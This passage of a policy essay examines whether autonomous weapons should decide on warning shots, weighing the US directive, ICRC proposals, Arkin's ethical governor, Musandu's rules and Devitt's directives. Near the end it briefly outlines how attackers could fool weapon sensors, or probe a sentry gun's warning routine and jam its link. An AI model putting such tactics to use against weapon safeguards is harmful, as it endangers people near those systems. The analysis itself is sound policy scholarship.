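If the phrase about human judgment survives, it can still be read narrowly, so that a commander who can approve or veto a strike has exercised enough judgment. The directive gives this reading a good deal of support, because it defines operator-supervised weapons by the operator's power to stop an engagement and does not mention alternatives. By then, the commander has also made other choices, such as where to send the weapon and when to switch it on.

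A broader reading starts from the words "over the use of force". Force comes in degrees, and the directive covers both non-lethal and lethal force. Users must also follow the applicable rules of engagement. The American test of necessity in self-defence is that no other effective means exists, and an officer can't properly apply it if the only alternative is to do nothing.

A hypothetical example shows how much the missing option can matter. Suppose 100 unidentified boats approach a ship, 20 of them hostile, and the officer can't tell which. If the officer considers letting an attacker through five times as bad as shooting at a harmless boat, the officer should fire whenever the chance that a boat is hostile exceeds one in six. Each boat has a one-in-five chance of being hostile, so an officer with only a yes-or-no button fires at all 100, including the 80 harmless ones.

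If the same officer can fire a warning shot first, 72 of the 80 harmless boats might turn away while all the attackers keep coming. The officer would then fire at the remaining 28 boats, 8 of which are harmless. With only the yes-or-no button, the same officer, with the same values and initial knowledge, would fire at ten times as many harmless boats. The warning shot helps less if harmless crews misunderstand it, and not at all if there is no time to fire one.

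Defenders of the narrow reading can reply that the officer could veto the strike and then warn the target with a siren or a sailor's rifle. That is a good answer for a crewed ship, since the Department never requires one weapon to provide every option. But on an uncrewed boat, the gun may be the only means of firing a warning.

Under the present wording, a lawyer could therefore defend a gun that gives the commander only a yes-or-no choice, but what level of judgment is "appropriate" depends on the situation. Where the ROE permit warning shots and there is time to fire one, a design that prevents them gives the commander less than an appropriate level of judgment. The same objection applies to software that selects the response and leaves the officer only to confirm it.

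### Deveraux's four pillars

In *A Human-Centric Framework*, Deveraux (2026) argues that the Pentagon pays too much attention to what an operator can do after activating an autonomous weapon. The monograph, published by the US Army War College's Strategic Studies Institute, gives his own views rather than Army policy. In his view, a human is always in control, because humans design these weapons, give them missions and decide where and when to use them. He thinks the directive gives detailed guidance on developing such weapons but too little on employing them, and he wants the Pentagon to specify what commanders must do before activating one.

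His framework has four pillars. Its summary does not include a warning-shot rule, so the last column below illustrates where one could go.

| Pillar | What Deveraux proposes | A possible warning-shot rule |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | Train and certify the people who plan for and use the weapons | Teach them how people misread warnings |
| Authority | Let a commander release the weapon after a trained staff has planned the mission, without holding approval at needlessly high levels | Name who may order a warning shot and who may skip it |
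| Restrictions | Limit the targets and situations, and use a checklist to set further limits for each mission | Forbid aimed fire until an officer has ordered a warning or ruled one out |
| Accountability | Investigate unintended engagements and share the lessons, perhaps through a database like the one for aviation mishaps | Report every warning shot, including those that worked |

The rule belongs mainly under restrictions, because Deveraux expects most limits to depend on the mission. A checklist could require somebody to state, before the weapon leaves port, whether civilians may enter the area, whether they would recognise a warning, and what the weapon should do if it can't give one. To show how well warnings work, Deveraux's mishap database would have to cover successful warnings as well as failures.

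Deveraux argues that proper planning by a certified staff satisfies the judgment required to launch. That is persuasive for a strike on a known missile launcher, but less so for a warning shot, which produces its most useful information after the weapon is active. A staff planning a patrol can't know how a particular crew will react to a warning burst. It can write an instruction for each reaction it foresees, but a boat that slows down, turns halfway and starts again may fit none of them.

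A drone strike in Ukraine shows how much an early decision may leave undecided. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* describes a *New York Times* investigation of the attack, which killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. According to the investigation, Russian operators directed the drone to the station, and its software then picked the specific target, probably propane tanks. Humans had chosen the place, so by Deveraux's account they were in control. Focusing on planning, as he does, makes it easier to hold them responsible, but it would not have given anyone a later chance to reconsider.

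His framework could handle this by treating a likely need for warnings as a reason to keep an operator on the mission. The checklist would then allow fully autonomous fire if the planners expect only missiles, but not if they expect fishing boats. He already treats missile defence separately, as teamwork between people and machines.

Deveraux wants one organisation to take charge of training and guidance for these weapons, and suggests the Army's centres for artillery or aviation. A new joint headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, might now take the job. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon wants the command to start operating by 1 October 2027. The memo sets deadlines for career fields, legal powers and the choice of a commander, but she does not report one for rules on using the weapons.

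### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict and helps victims of war, defines autonomous weapons similarly to the US directive but reaches a stricter conclusion. Outlook India reports that an autonomous weapon's sensors detect features such as heat, shape or speed, and that software compares them with a stored target profile.

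The ICRC's main concern, in a position it adopted in 2021, is that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target or know exactly when and where the weapon will apply force. A commander who doesn't know which boat the gun will fire at therefore can't consider whether that boat's crew needs a warning first.

The ICRC still held this position in November 2026. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the ICRC called for a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target humans, and to restrict the rest. In 2021 it had proposed limiting the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations of use, for example to those where no civilians are present. It also wanted people to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time.

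Several of these limits resemble those in the American directive, but the ICRC wants a treaty to set them, whereas the Pentagon lets commanders choose the time and area that suit their intentions. The ICRC would also ban an automatic sentry gun that shoots people, while the Pentagon would have senior officials review it.

A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would require a human to decide whether to shoot at a man walking towards a fence, but it wouldn't clearly cover warning shots. A manufacturer could sell a gun that automatically fires only beside people and argue that it doesn't target anyone. The ICRC's reasons for the ban would still apply to some extent, since an error of a few metres can kill and the software can't tell whether the man has understood the warning. Diplomats could close this gap by extending the ban to any automatic firing of live rounds near people.

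### Warning civilians before an attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on protecting the victims of war, requires an "effective advance warning" of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit one. It does not require warning shots, though people sometimes cite it as if it did. The United States has not joined the treaty but accepts a duty to warn civilians under older law.

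That duty protects bystanders. An army that plans to bomb an arms depot may have to warn the families next door by telephone, leaflet or broadcast so they can leave, but it owes no such warning to the soldiers inside. A warning shot is normally addressed to the person the shooter suspects. An army whose gun fires a warning at every boat could therefore still breach Article 57 if nobody told the people in the harbour behind the boats that an attack was coming. Warning a town by radio also does not help an army learn anything about the driver of an approaching car.

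Israel has blurred the two by "roof knocking", in which its forces drop a small munition on a building to tell the occupants to leave before a larger strike. Like the crew of B-59, the occupants have to work out whether an explosion is a warning or an attack. A UN inquiry into the Gaza fighting of 2008–09 concluded that the technique was not effective as a warning and was itself a form of attack on the people inside.

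Article 57 also puts the duty to verify a target on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but its clause on warnings does not specify who must give them. A government could probably let software make the telephone calls, but someone would still have to judge whether a warning was likely to be effective and whether circumstances ruled one out.

### Schmitt and Thurnher on what the law requires

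Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, American specialists in the law of armed conflict, rejected the idea that the law always requires a human to approve an attack. In "Out of the Loop", a 2013 article in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, they argued that autonomy alone does not make a weapon unlawful. Even a weapon that could not distinguish soldiers from civilians might be lawful where there are no civilians, such as in a remote desert or parts of the high seas.

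This view still holds people responsible for programming the weapon and deciding to launch it. Operators could also set in advance how much risk to civilians the weapon may accept, and update that limit as the situation changes. On this view, the legal test is whether the attack complies with the law, and an earlier human decision can be enough to meet it.

The ICRC and its allies accept that humans decide earlier but doubt that this is enough. The disagreement is mostly about how much a person must know about a particular attack for the decision to count as theirs. An officer who sets a gun to fire on fast, low contacts heading for the ship knows nearly everything that matters about the missile it will hit, but one who sets it to fire on boats that ignore a warning knows much less about who will be aboard.

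Schmitt and Thurnher's argument leaves some room for a human at that point. The law requires attackers to take feasible precautions and to choose the means that spare civilians more, if they lose no military advantage by doing so. If keeping an officer in charge of the warning shot would save fishermen without losing any military advantage, the duty to take precautions could require an officer there, even though no general rule does. An operator of an uncrewed boat with several minutes to spare would often meet this condition, but a crew facing four missiles would not.

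Their analysis also concerns armed conflict, but coast guards and navies fire many warning shots in peacetime, when stricter rules apply, such as those in the *Saiga* judgment. A gun could meet all of Schmitt and Thurnher's wartime requirements and still be unlawful on a fisheries patrol.

### The UN talks at the end of 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. They decide by consensus, so one government can block a proposal. In September 2026 they agreed on basic elements of a definition, according to Outlook India. In November they met in Geneva for a five-day review conference.

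Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiations on a binding agreement. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", and the final text used "develop" instead.

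The conference ended early on 21 November with a two-year mandate. A group of government experts will develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, A News reports. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) points out that the agreement creates no new restrictions.

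The conference president expects the experts to work out which weapons the law can prohibit and which it can only regulate. A rule that only a person may decide whether to fire a warning shot would fit more easily among the regulations, perhaps as one condition for using an armed boat or a sentry gun near civilians. If the experts leave it out, each government will have to decide for itself whether to adopt it, and two navies that meet at sea may follow different rules.

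## Ronald Arkin's ethical governor and other proposals to program the choice

Some researchers want to write the rules on using force into a weapon's software, so that it can apply them when no commander is watching. The best-known attempt is by Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009) reports on a three-year project for the US Army Research Office, in which his laboratory surveyed opinion on armed robots and designed an artificial "conscience" for one. The part most relevant to warning shots is the ethical governor, software that can block an attack before the robot carries it out.

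Arkin set out the theory in a long report in 2007 and developed it in a 2009 book. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, quotes Arkin's description of the steps in the 2007 report as "very preliminary and subject to major revision". Arkin (2013) wrote that he does not advocate using robots as weapons but considers it largely inevitable. He therefore wants international law to restrain these weapons, and he accepts that public discussion might end in a ban.

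One later proposal sorts possible attacks by a list of switching rules, and another has a commander record decisions before the weapon leaves. The published procedures include no specific step for a warning shot, so any account of how each design would handle one is largely inference.

### How the governor filters an attack

The name comes from the device that James Watt fitted to steam engines to keep them running within safe limits. A robot's ordinary control software proposes an action, such as firing a missile at a convoy. The governor sits between that software and the weapon, and puts the proposal through five steps:

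1. It turns sensor data and mission information into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a hospital".
2. It compares the certainty that the target is what it seems to be, written λ, with a minimum, τ, that people set before the mission. If λ is below τ, the robot may not attack.
3. It checks the prohibitions, which come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement (ROE). A single violation blocks the attack.
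4. It checks the obligations, which come from the ROE. At least one must require the attack.
5. It searches the available weapons and firing positions for a combination that should destroy the target with the least harm to others. If even the best one would do too much harm for the target's importance, it blocks the attack.

The fourth step makes restraint the default. If a robot has a lawful target in view but no order obliging it to fire, it continues its mission.

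The governor stores the laws of war in long-term memory and the rules of engagement for a particular mission in short-term memory. Every constraint has an on-off flag so that an operator can override it. Changing the stored laws requires two-key permission.

Arkin's laboratory demonstrated a prototype on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a cemetery funeral, in a zone where it was allowed to attack. The control software proposed an attack, and the governor blocked it because the cemetery counted as protected cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy stood near a hospital, a full apartment building and a taxi. The governor rejected firing positions that would have damaged either building, then approved a 500-pound bomb from a position that would spare both but might kill the people in the taxi.

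The laboratory invented the weapon data and the table of tolerable harm, and its simulation assumed that the drone could confidently identify the enemy. Just Security, a law and policy site, notes that Arkin's book also assumes all the other necessary technologies exist. The demonstrations therefore show that the logic can block an attack, but not that a real sensor could distinguish a soldier from a mourner.

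### A permission among orders and bans

The governor's constraints either forbid an action or oblige it. The Sanremo handbook's rule 23C does neither, because it only permits warning shots.

An engineer would have to classify a burst aimed to miss as either lethal or non-lethal, and neither choice would produce the result that the drafter of a rule like 23C would want. If the burst counts as lethal because it uses live rounds, the governor blocks it unless an order obliges the robot to fire. If it counts as non-lethal, the governor permits it without checking what lies behind the aiming point, because it checks only lethal actions.

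The prototype's search for a weapon also rules out warning shots, because it covers only firing positions that will neutralise the target. Arkin's broader design would search a wider range of responses, including doing nothing, changing the firing pattern and changing the aim. An engineer could add a deliberate miss to that list.

A compulsory warning fits the governor much better. The engineer could prohibit the gun from firing at a person before it has fired a warning, and the governor would block aimed fire until then. This rule resembles the "shall" in the American statute on stopping vessels. The statute makes an exception when a warning would unreasonably endanger people nearby. Programming that exception would require a second condition, and someone would have to define "unreasonably" in advance.

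A warn-first rule would normally be part of the mission's rules of engagement. The two-key permission covers only the stored laws, so an operator in a hurry might find it easier to switch off the warning rule than the protection for a hospital.

Left Foot Forward (2010), a British political blog, objected that most of Arkin's examples take place in "kill zones", including the Korean demilitarized zone, where planners assume any intruder is an enemy soldier. This assumption matters more for a warning shot than whether the robot calls out first. If the software treats everyone in the zone as an enemy, a warning can give an intruder a chance to surrender, but it can't help establish who the intruder is. Many of the people whom guards detect in that zone may be trying to escape from North Korea, as an earlier section described.

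### Musandu's fourteen switching rules

In *Humanitarian Algorithms*, Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, criticises Arkin's governor for slowing the weapon down, depending on people to adjust it and not learning by itself. He also thinks it might block many legitimate attacks, because the real world contains more situations than anyone has programmed for. He has a point, since the governor blocks any attack that no order requires, even in situations nobody foresaw, but for a gun at a fence that is mostly an advantage.

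In Musandu's own design, the software compiles a "codified key" each time it senses a target. The key records such things as the time, the target's position and behaviour, and whether the target seems hostile, friendly, neutral or undetermined. It then triggers one of fourteen rules. These matter most for a warning shot:

- **Rule 1** carries out an attack that people programmed in advance.
- **Rule 2** covers attacks that no rule forbids, and invites a human operator to carry them out.
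- **Rule 3** prevents attacks that the laws of war or the ROE forbid.
- **Rule 4** attacks an aggressor whose hostile action the weapon has detected.
- **Rule 8** keeps track of someone who has obeyed a demand to surrender, without attacking.
- **Rule 9**, which he calls "Gotcha", attacks a target whose behaviour has shown the weapon that it is hostile.

If a key triggers more than one rule, the system treats this as an anomaly and waits for another key.

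Rule 2 refers uncertain cases to a human operator, who could decide to fire a warning shot instead of attacking. But the system prompts the operator to carry out an attack, so the screen would also need to offer a warning shot. The system also consults the operator only when an attack would be permitted. If the rules of engagement forbid firing at an unidentified person, Rule 3 applies and the system does not consult the operator, although this may be exactly when a warning would help.

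Musandu writes that a weapon may use unsupervised learning, in which software finds patterns without people labelling examples, only to restrain or check an attack. In his view, a weapon that started attacks on that basis would be deciding for itself. Rule 9 seems to conflict with this, because it lets a weapon attack based on what it has learned by watching. He presumably means the rule to work within limits that people set before the mission.

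### Devitt's advance control directives

In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Devitt proposes an "advance control directive" in which a commander records what an autonomous system may do while nobody can communicate with it. Devitt models it on the advance care directive in medicine, which patients sign to record the treatments they would accept or refuse if they later became unable to decide.

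The commander would first work through possible situations in simulation with lawyers, engineers and experienced operators. They would slow down the decisions of a fast weapon and speed up those of a slow one, so that people could follow both. The signed directive would describe the weapon, the conditions and missions it covers, the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, and who is responsible for which functions. The weapon would log its actions and send the log once communications resumed.

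Devitt argues that if a military considers an autonomous weapon justified in a particular case, it should spell out the justification in a directive, though she does not endorse any particular weapon or set out specific legal limits. She also wants commanders to answer for what the system fails to do, such as stopping for a stranded boat. A directive for a sentry gun should therefore cover when the gun must not fire as well as when it may.

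Devitt reports a wealth of evidence that care directives fail to produce the results that matter to patients, because decisions near the end of life change quickly and it is hard to discuss every possibility beforehand. A battlefield is at least as unpredictable. She argues that engineers can restrict a machine to a small set of functions, which may be easier to plan for. But the machine can't reconsider the agreement, whereas a doctor or relative may notice that the patient's situation is not the one the directive describes.

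### A silent person at a fence

Suppose a remote-controlled gun guards the fence around a fuel depot. At night, its sensors detect a person 150 metres away, walking towards the fence at 1.4 metres per second. A loudspeaker plays a challenge, but the person does not answer. The ROE permit warning shots, but only the duty officer may decide to fire at the person. When the person is 100 metres away, about 70 seconds from the fence, the link to the officer fails.

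| | Ethical governor | Switching rules | Advance control directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link working | Blocks aimed fire and notifies the officer | Rule 2 invites the officer to act | The officer decides |
| Link lost | Goes on blocking, but the notice reaches nobody | Rule 2 has nobody to invite, while Rules 1, 4 and 9 still work | The gun follows the officer's recorded instructions |
| Warning shot after the link fails | None, unless an engineer has added one | None, unless someone programmed it in advance | Only if the directive allows it |

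The governor holds fire because the person's identification is not certain enough and no order obliges it to attack. Losing the link may make it even less likely to fire, because that cuts off any outside intelligence about the person. But its published algorithm does not check whether the link is working. If the mission rules had obliged the gun to stop identified attackers, and the identification had been certain enough, it would have fired with nobody able to intervene.

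The switching rules produce the most worrying result. Losing the link removes the officer who might have chosen a warning shot, but Rule 9 can still operate without an officer. If the person starts running, perhaps because the loudspeaker frightened them, the software might relabel them as hostile and start an attack. If Rule 2 applied at the same time, the safeguard against conflicting rules might delay this, but perhaps only until the next key. Musandu has no rule for a lost link, but a designer could add one that switches off Rule 9 whenever the officer can't respond.

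Devitt intends her directives for this situation. The officer might have written: "If the link is down, repeat the challenge in two languages and wait 15 seconds. If the person keeps coming and nobody else is in view, fire one burst into the bank on the left. Then hold fire." The officer has chosen the warning shot without seeing the person it is meant to warn. If the person then does something the officer did not foresee, such as lying down or waving a cloth, the gun still holds fire.

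That final instruction matters because software can easily give too much weight to repeated warnings. When certainty is too low for an attack, Arkin's design allows the robot to use tactics that increase it, and a warning shot could be one of them. Suppose the software starts with an estimate of 20 percent that a person is an attacker, and that nine in ten attackers and three in ten harmless people ignore a warning burst. One ignored burst raises the estimate to 43 percent. If the software treats each further ignored burst as independent evidence, the estimate rises to 69 percent after the second, 87 percent after the third and 95 percent after the fourth, which would pass a threshold of 90 percent.

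But someone who did not understand the first burst probably won't understand the fourth. If everyone who ignores the first also ignores the rest, the later bursts add no information, and the true probability that the person is an attacker stays at 43 percent. The gun would then treat someone who is more likely harmless than hostile as a confirmed attacker. A human guard can make the same mistake, but may begin to wonder whether the person is deaf.

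Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, distinguish direct control, where a person can step in, for example by overriding the machine, from indirect control, which rests on how far people can trust the machine's performance. When the link to the operator fails, only indirect control remains. Since its 2012 edition, the US directive has required a weapon that cannot engage as intended to seek its operator's input or stop, and Firlej and Taeihagh count this rule as direct control. With no link, the weapon can only stop, and it is unclear whether a warning shot would count as stopping or continuing.

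### The case for programming the choice

Arkin is drawn to robots largely because they are consistent, and he hopes they might act more humanely than people under severe stress. According to Left Foot Forward, his reasons are that robots have no desire for self-preservation and no tendency to "scenario fulfilment", the habit of fitting new information into an expected story. The crew of the *Vincennes* did this when they mistook a climbing airliner for a descending fighter. A program that requires a warning would apply the same rule at the end of a twelve-hour watch as at the start.

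The best reply is that a program also repeats its designers' mistakes consistently. If an engineer sets the warning distance too short, every gun with that software warns people too late. A defender of programming the choice can answer that one correction fixes every gun, while an army has to retrain its sentries one by one. This answer is convincing only if somebody looks for the mistakes by studying the people who turned back as well as those the guns shot.

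Besides lacking fear, a machine doesn't get bored. Devitt argues that people's attention fades when a system does very little for hours, so an officer nominally supervising a quiet fence may not be exercising much judgement. The US government also argued in the UN talks that an operator who presses a button by reflex to approve each recommended strike exercises little judgement, whereas "judgment can be implemented through the use of automation" (quoted in Firlej and Taeihagh).

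Boredom is a stronger reason to automate the watching than the shooting, because a better alarm could also address it. Devitt describes an uncrewed surveillance boat, the Ocius Bluebottle, that sails itself across the ocean but switches to remote operation when it needs human oversight, for example to avoid a collision. A sentry gun could likewise alert the officer when someone approaches and let the officer decide whether to fire a warning shot.

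The case for programming seems strongest when the link is down, because an alarm is then useless. Without recorded instructions, a gun that has lost its link either does nothing or, under some designs, attacks. Such instructions can preserve an option between doing nothing and attacking.

An opponent could accept this and still object to live rounds. A siren, a searchlight and a recorded voice all work without a link and are far less likely to kill a bystander. If a warning shot goes wrong, no one is watching to call an ambulance or explain the mistake, as the captain of the *Cony* reportedly did when he flashed an apology to B-59. The objection is hard to answer on land near civilians but weaker on open water, where engine noise can drown out a loudspeaker and there may be no bystanders for miles.

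### The case against

A machine may not be able to tell what the person at the fence is doing. Sparrow (2015) argues in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* that robots will have difficulty recognising surrender, partly because their perception is limited and partly because the meaning of an action depends on its context. A raised arm might be a surrender, a greeting or the start of a throw.

Defenders can reply that a warning shot requires less certainty than a shot at the person, because a mistaken one usually leaves everybody alive. That is fair about the shot itself, but somebody then has to interpret the person's reaction, which brings back the problem Sparrow describes. A gun that fires a warning without a communications link should therefore do nothing more until a human can look.

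The shot may also have a political meaning that the software can't weigh. Devitt writes that actions in war are political, and that states need to tie them to particular people so that other countries can judge whether the actions were appropriate. The meaning of a shot fired near the same fence can change within a day, if a demonstration gathers where a lone intruder walked that morning. In the survey Arkin reported, respondents found crowd control the least acceptable role for robots, while his report lists sentry duty among the roles robots could fill.

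A signed directive partly answers this objection, because a named officer has authorised the shot within stated limits. Musandu also has a rule that stops attacks when a ceasefire timetable takes effect, which the weapon can follow using its own clock. Neither the directive nor the rule helps if leaders agree on a truce while the link is down. An expiry time reduces this problem, since a gun whose permission lapses after two hours can't act on a decision much older than that.

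Stray rounds are a more practical worry, and Arkin's design could help with them. The software that rejected bombing positions near a hospital could also reject aiming points with people behind them. In the prototype's table, attacks on the least important targets are permissible only if they cause no collateral damage, and a designer could hold warning shots to the same standard. The software might then block an officer's order to fire a warning towards a busy road. Arkin found that 59 percent of respondents thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it found unethical. The check would still miss anyone the sensors had not detected.

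Blame becomes harder to assign when the choice is divided among several people and a program. Respondents to Arkin's survey held soldiers most responsible for the lethal errors of robots under their control. They blamed robots least, but 40 percent still held an autonomous robot responsible for its errors to a significant or very significant extent. They blamed the designer 31 percent less when the robot was an extension of a soldier than when it was autonomous. The typical respondent was a Western man in his twenties or thirties with considerable computer experience, and only 11 percent were women, so the figures are a poor guide to public opinion. They do suggest that some people would blame the weapon itself for a fatal warning shot, even though it cannot be punished.

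Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, describe a prototype that tries to settle responsibility before a mission by advising operators of what they are taking on. Devitt's signature serves a similar purpose. But she warns that capable soldiers can be blamed for a complex system that left them with little awareness or control. In her view, a commander is responsible only if experts have supplied the relevant facts and the consequences were reasonably foreseeable. An officer can foresee that a warning burst might make someone run, but may not foresee that the software will treat four ignored bursts as proof of an attack.

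Opponents may also learn the pattern. Musandu expects "induced attacks", in which someone tampers with or deceives the weapon to make it fire when it should not. Devitt gives the example of cardboard cut-outs of wheels that fool a sensor into reporting a truck. If the depot's gun always fires one burst and then waits ten seconds, an attacker could send a dummy towards the fence to find out where the gun reaches, then jam the link and act during the wait.

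The strongest reply is that harmless people benefit from learning the pattern too. A force could publish what its warnings look like and keep the rest of its defences secret. An attacker could then predict the warning but would learn little about what follows it. This approach works better if a warning never leads automatically to aimed fire, because a decoy can then make the force waste a few rounds but can't provoke an attack on somebody else.

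### What researchers have tested

The governor's two simulated demonstrations involved no warnings and no lost link. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, wrote that it was unclear when, if ever, the US Department of Defense would use the governor. Musandu published no code or test results, and Devitt proposes a method but does not try it on a weapon.

Events in 2026 have made part of Musandu's argument outdated. In 2014 he dismissed an advanced form of image recognition as impractical for drones because it was right only 15.8 percent of the time across 20,000 categories and needed far too large a computer. The Russian drone that hit the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia reportedly picked its own target, but the strike killed civilians, so it doesn't support Arkin's assumption that robots will be able to identify targets accurately. In BAE's boat trial, the coxswain approved the target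 much as an operator would under Rule 2.

Researchers could usefully test a programmed warning in simulation, without a live weapon. Devitt describes a tool that adds sensor errors and message delays to an existing military simulation, though it needs more development before formal checks. Researchers could ask officers to write directives for the fence, then show the same officers simulated encounters and ask what they would order with the link working. They could then identify which instructions to remove by finding the cases where an officer's live order differed from the recorded one.
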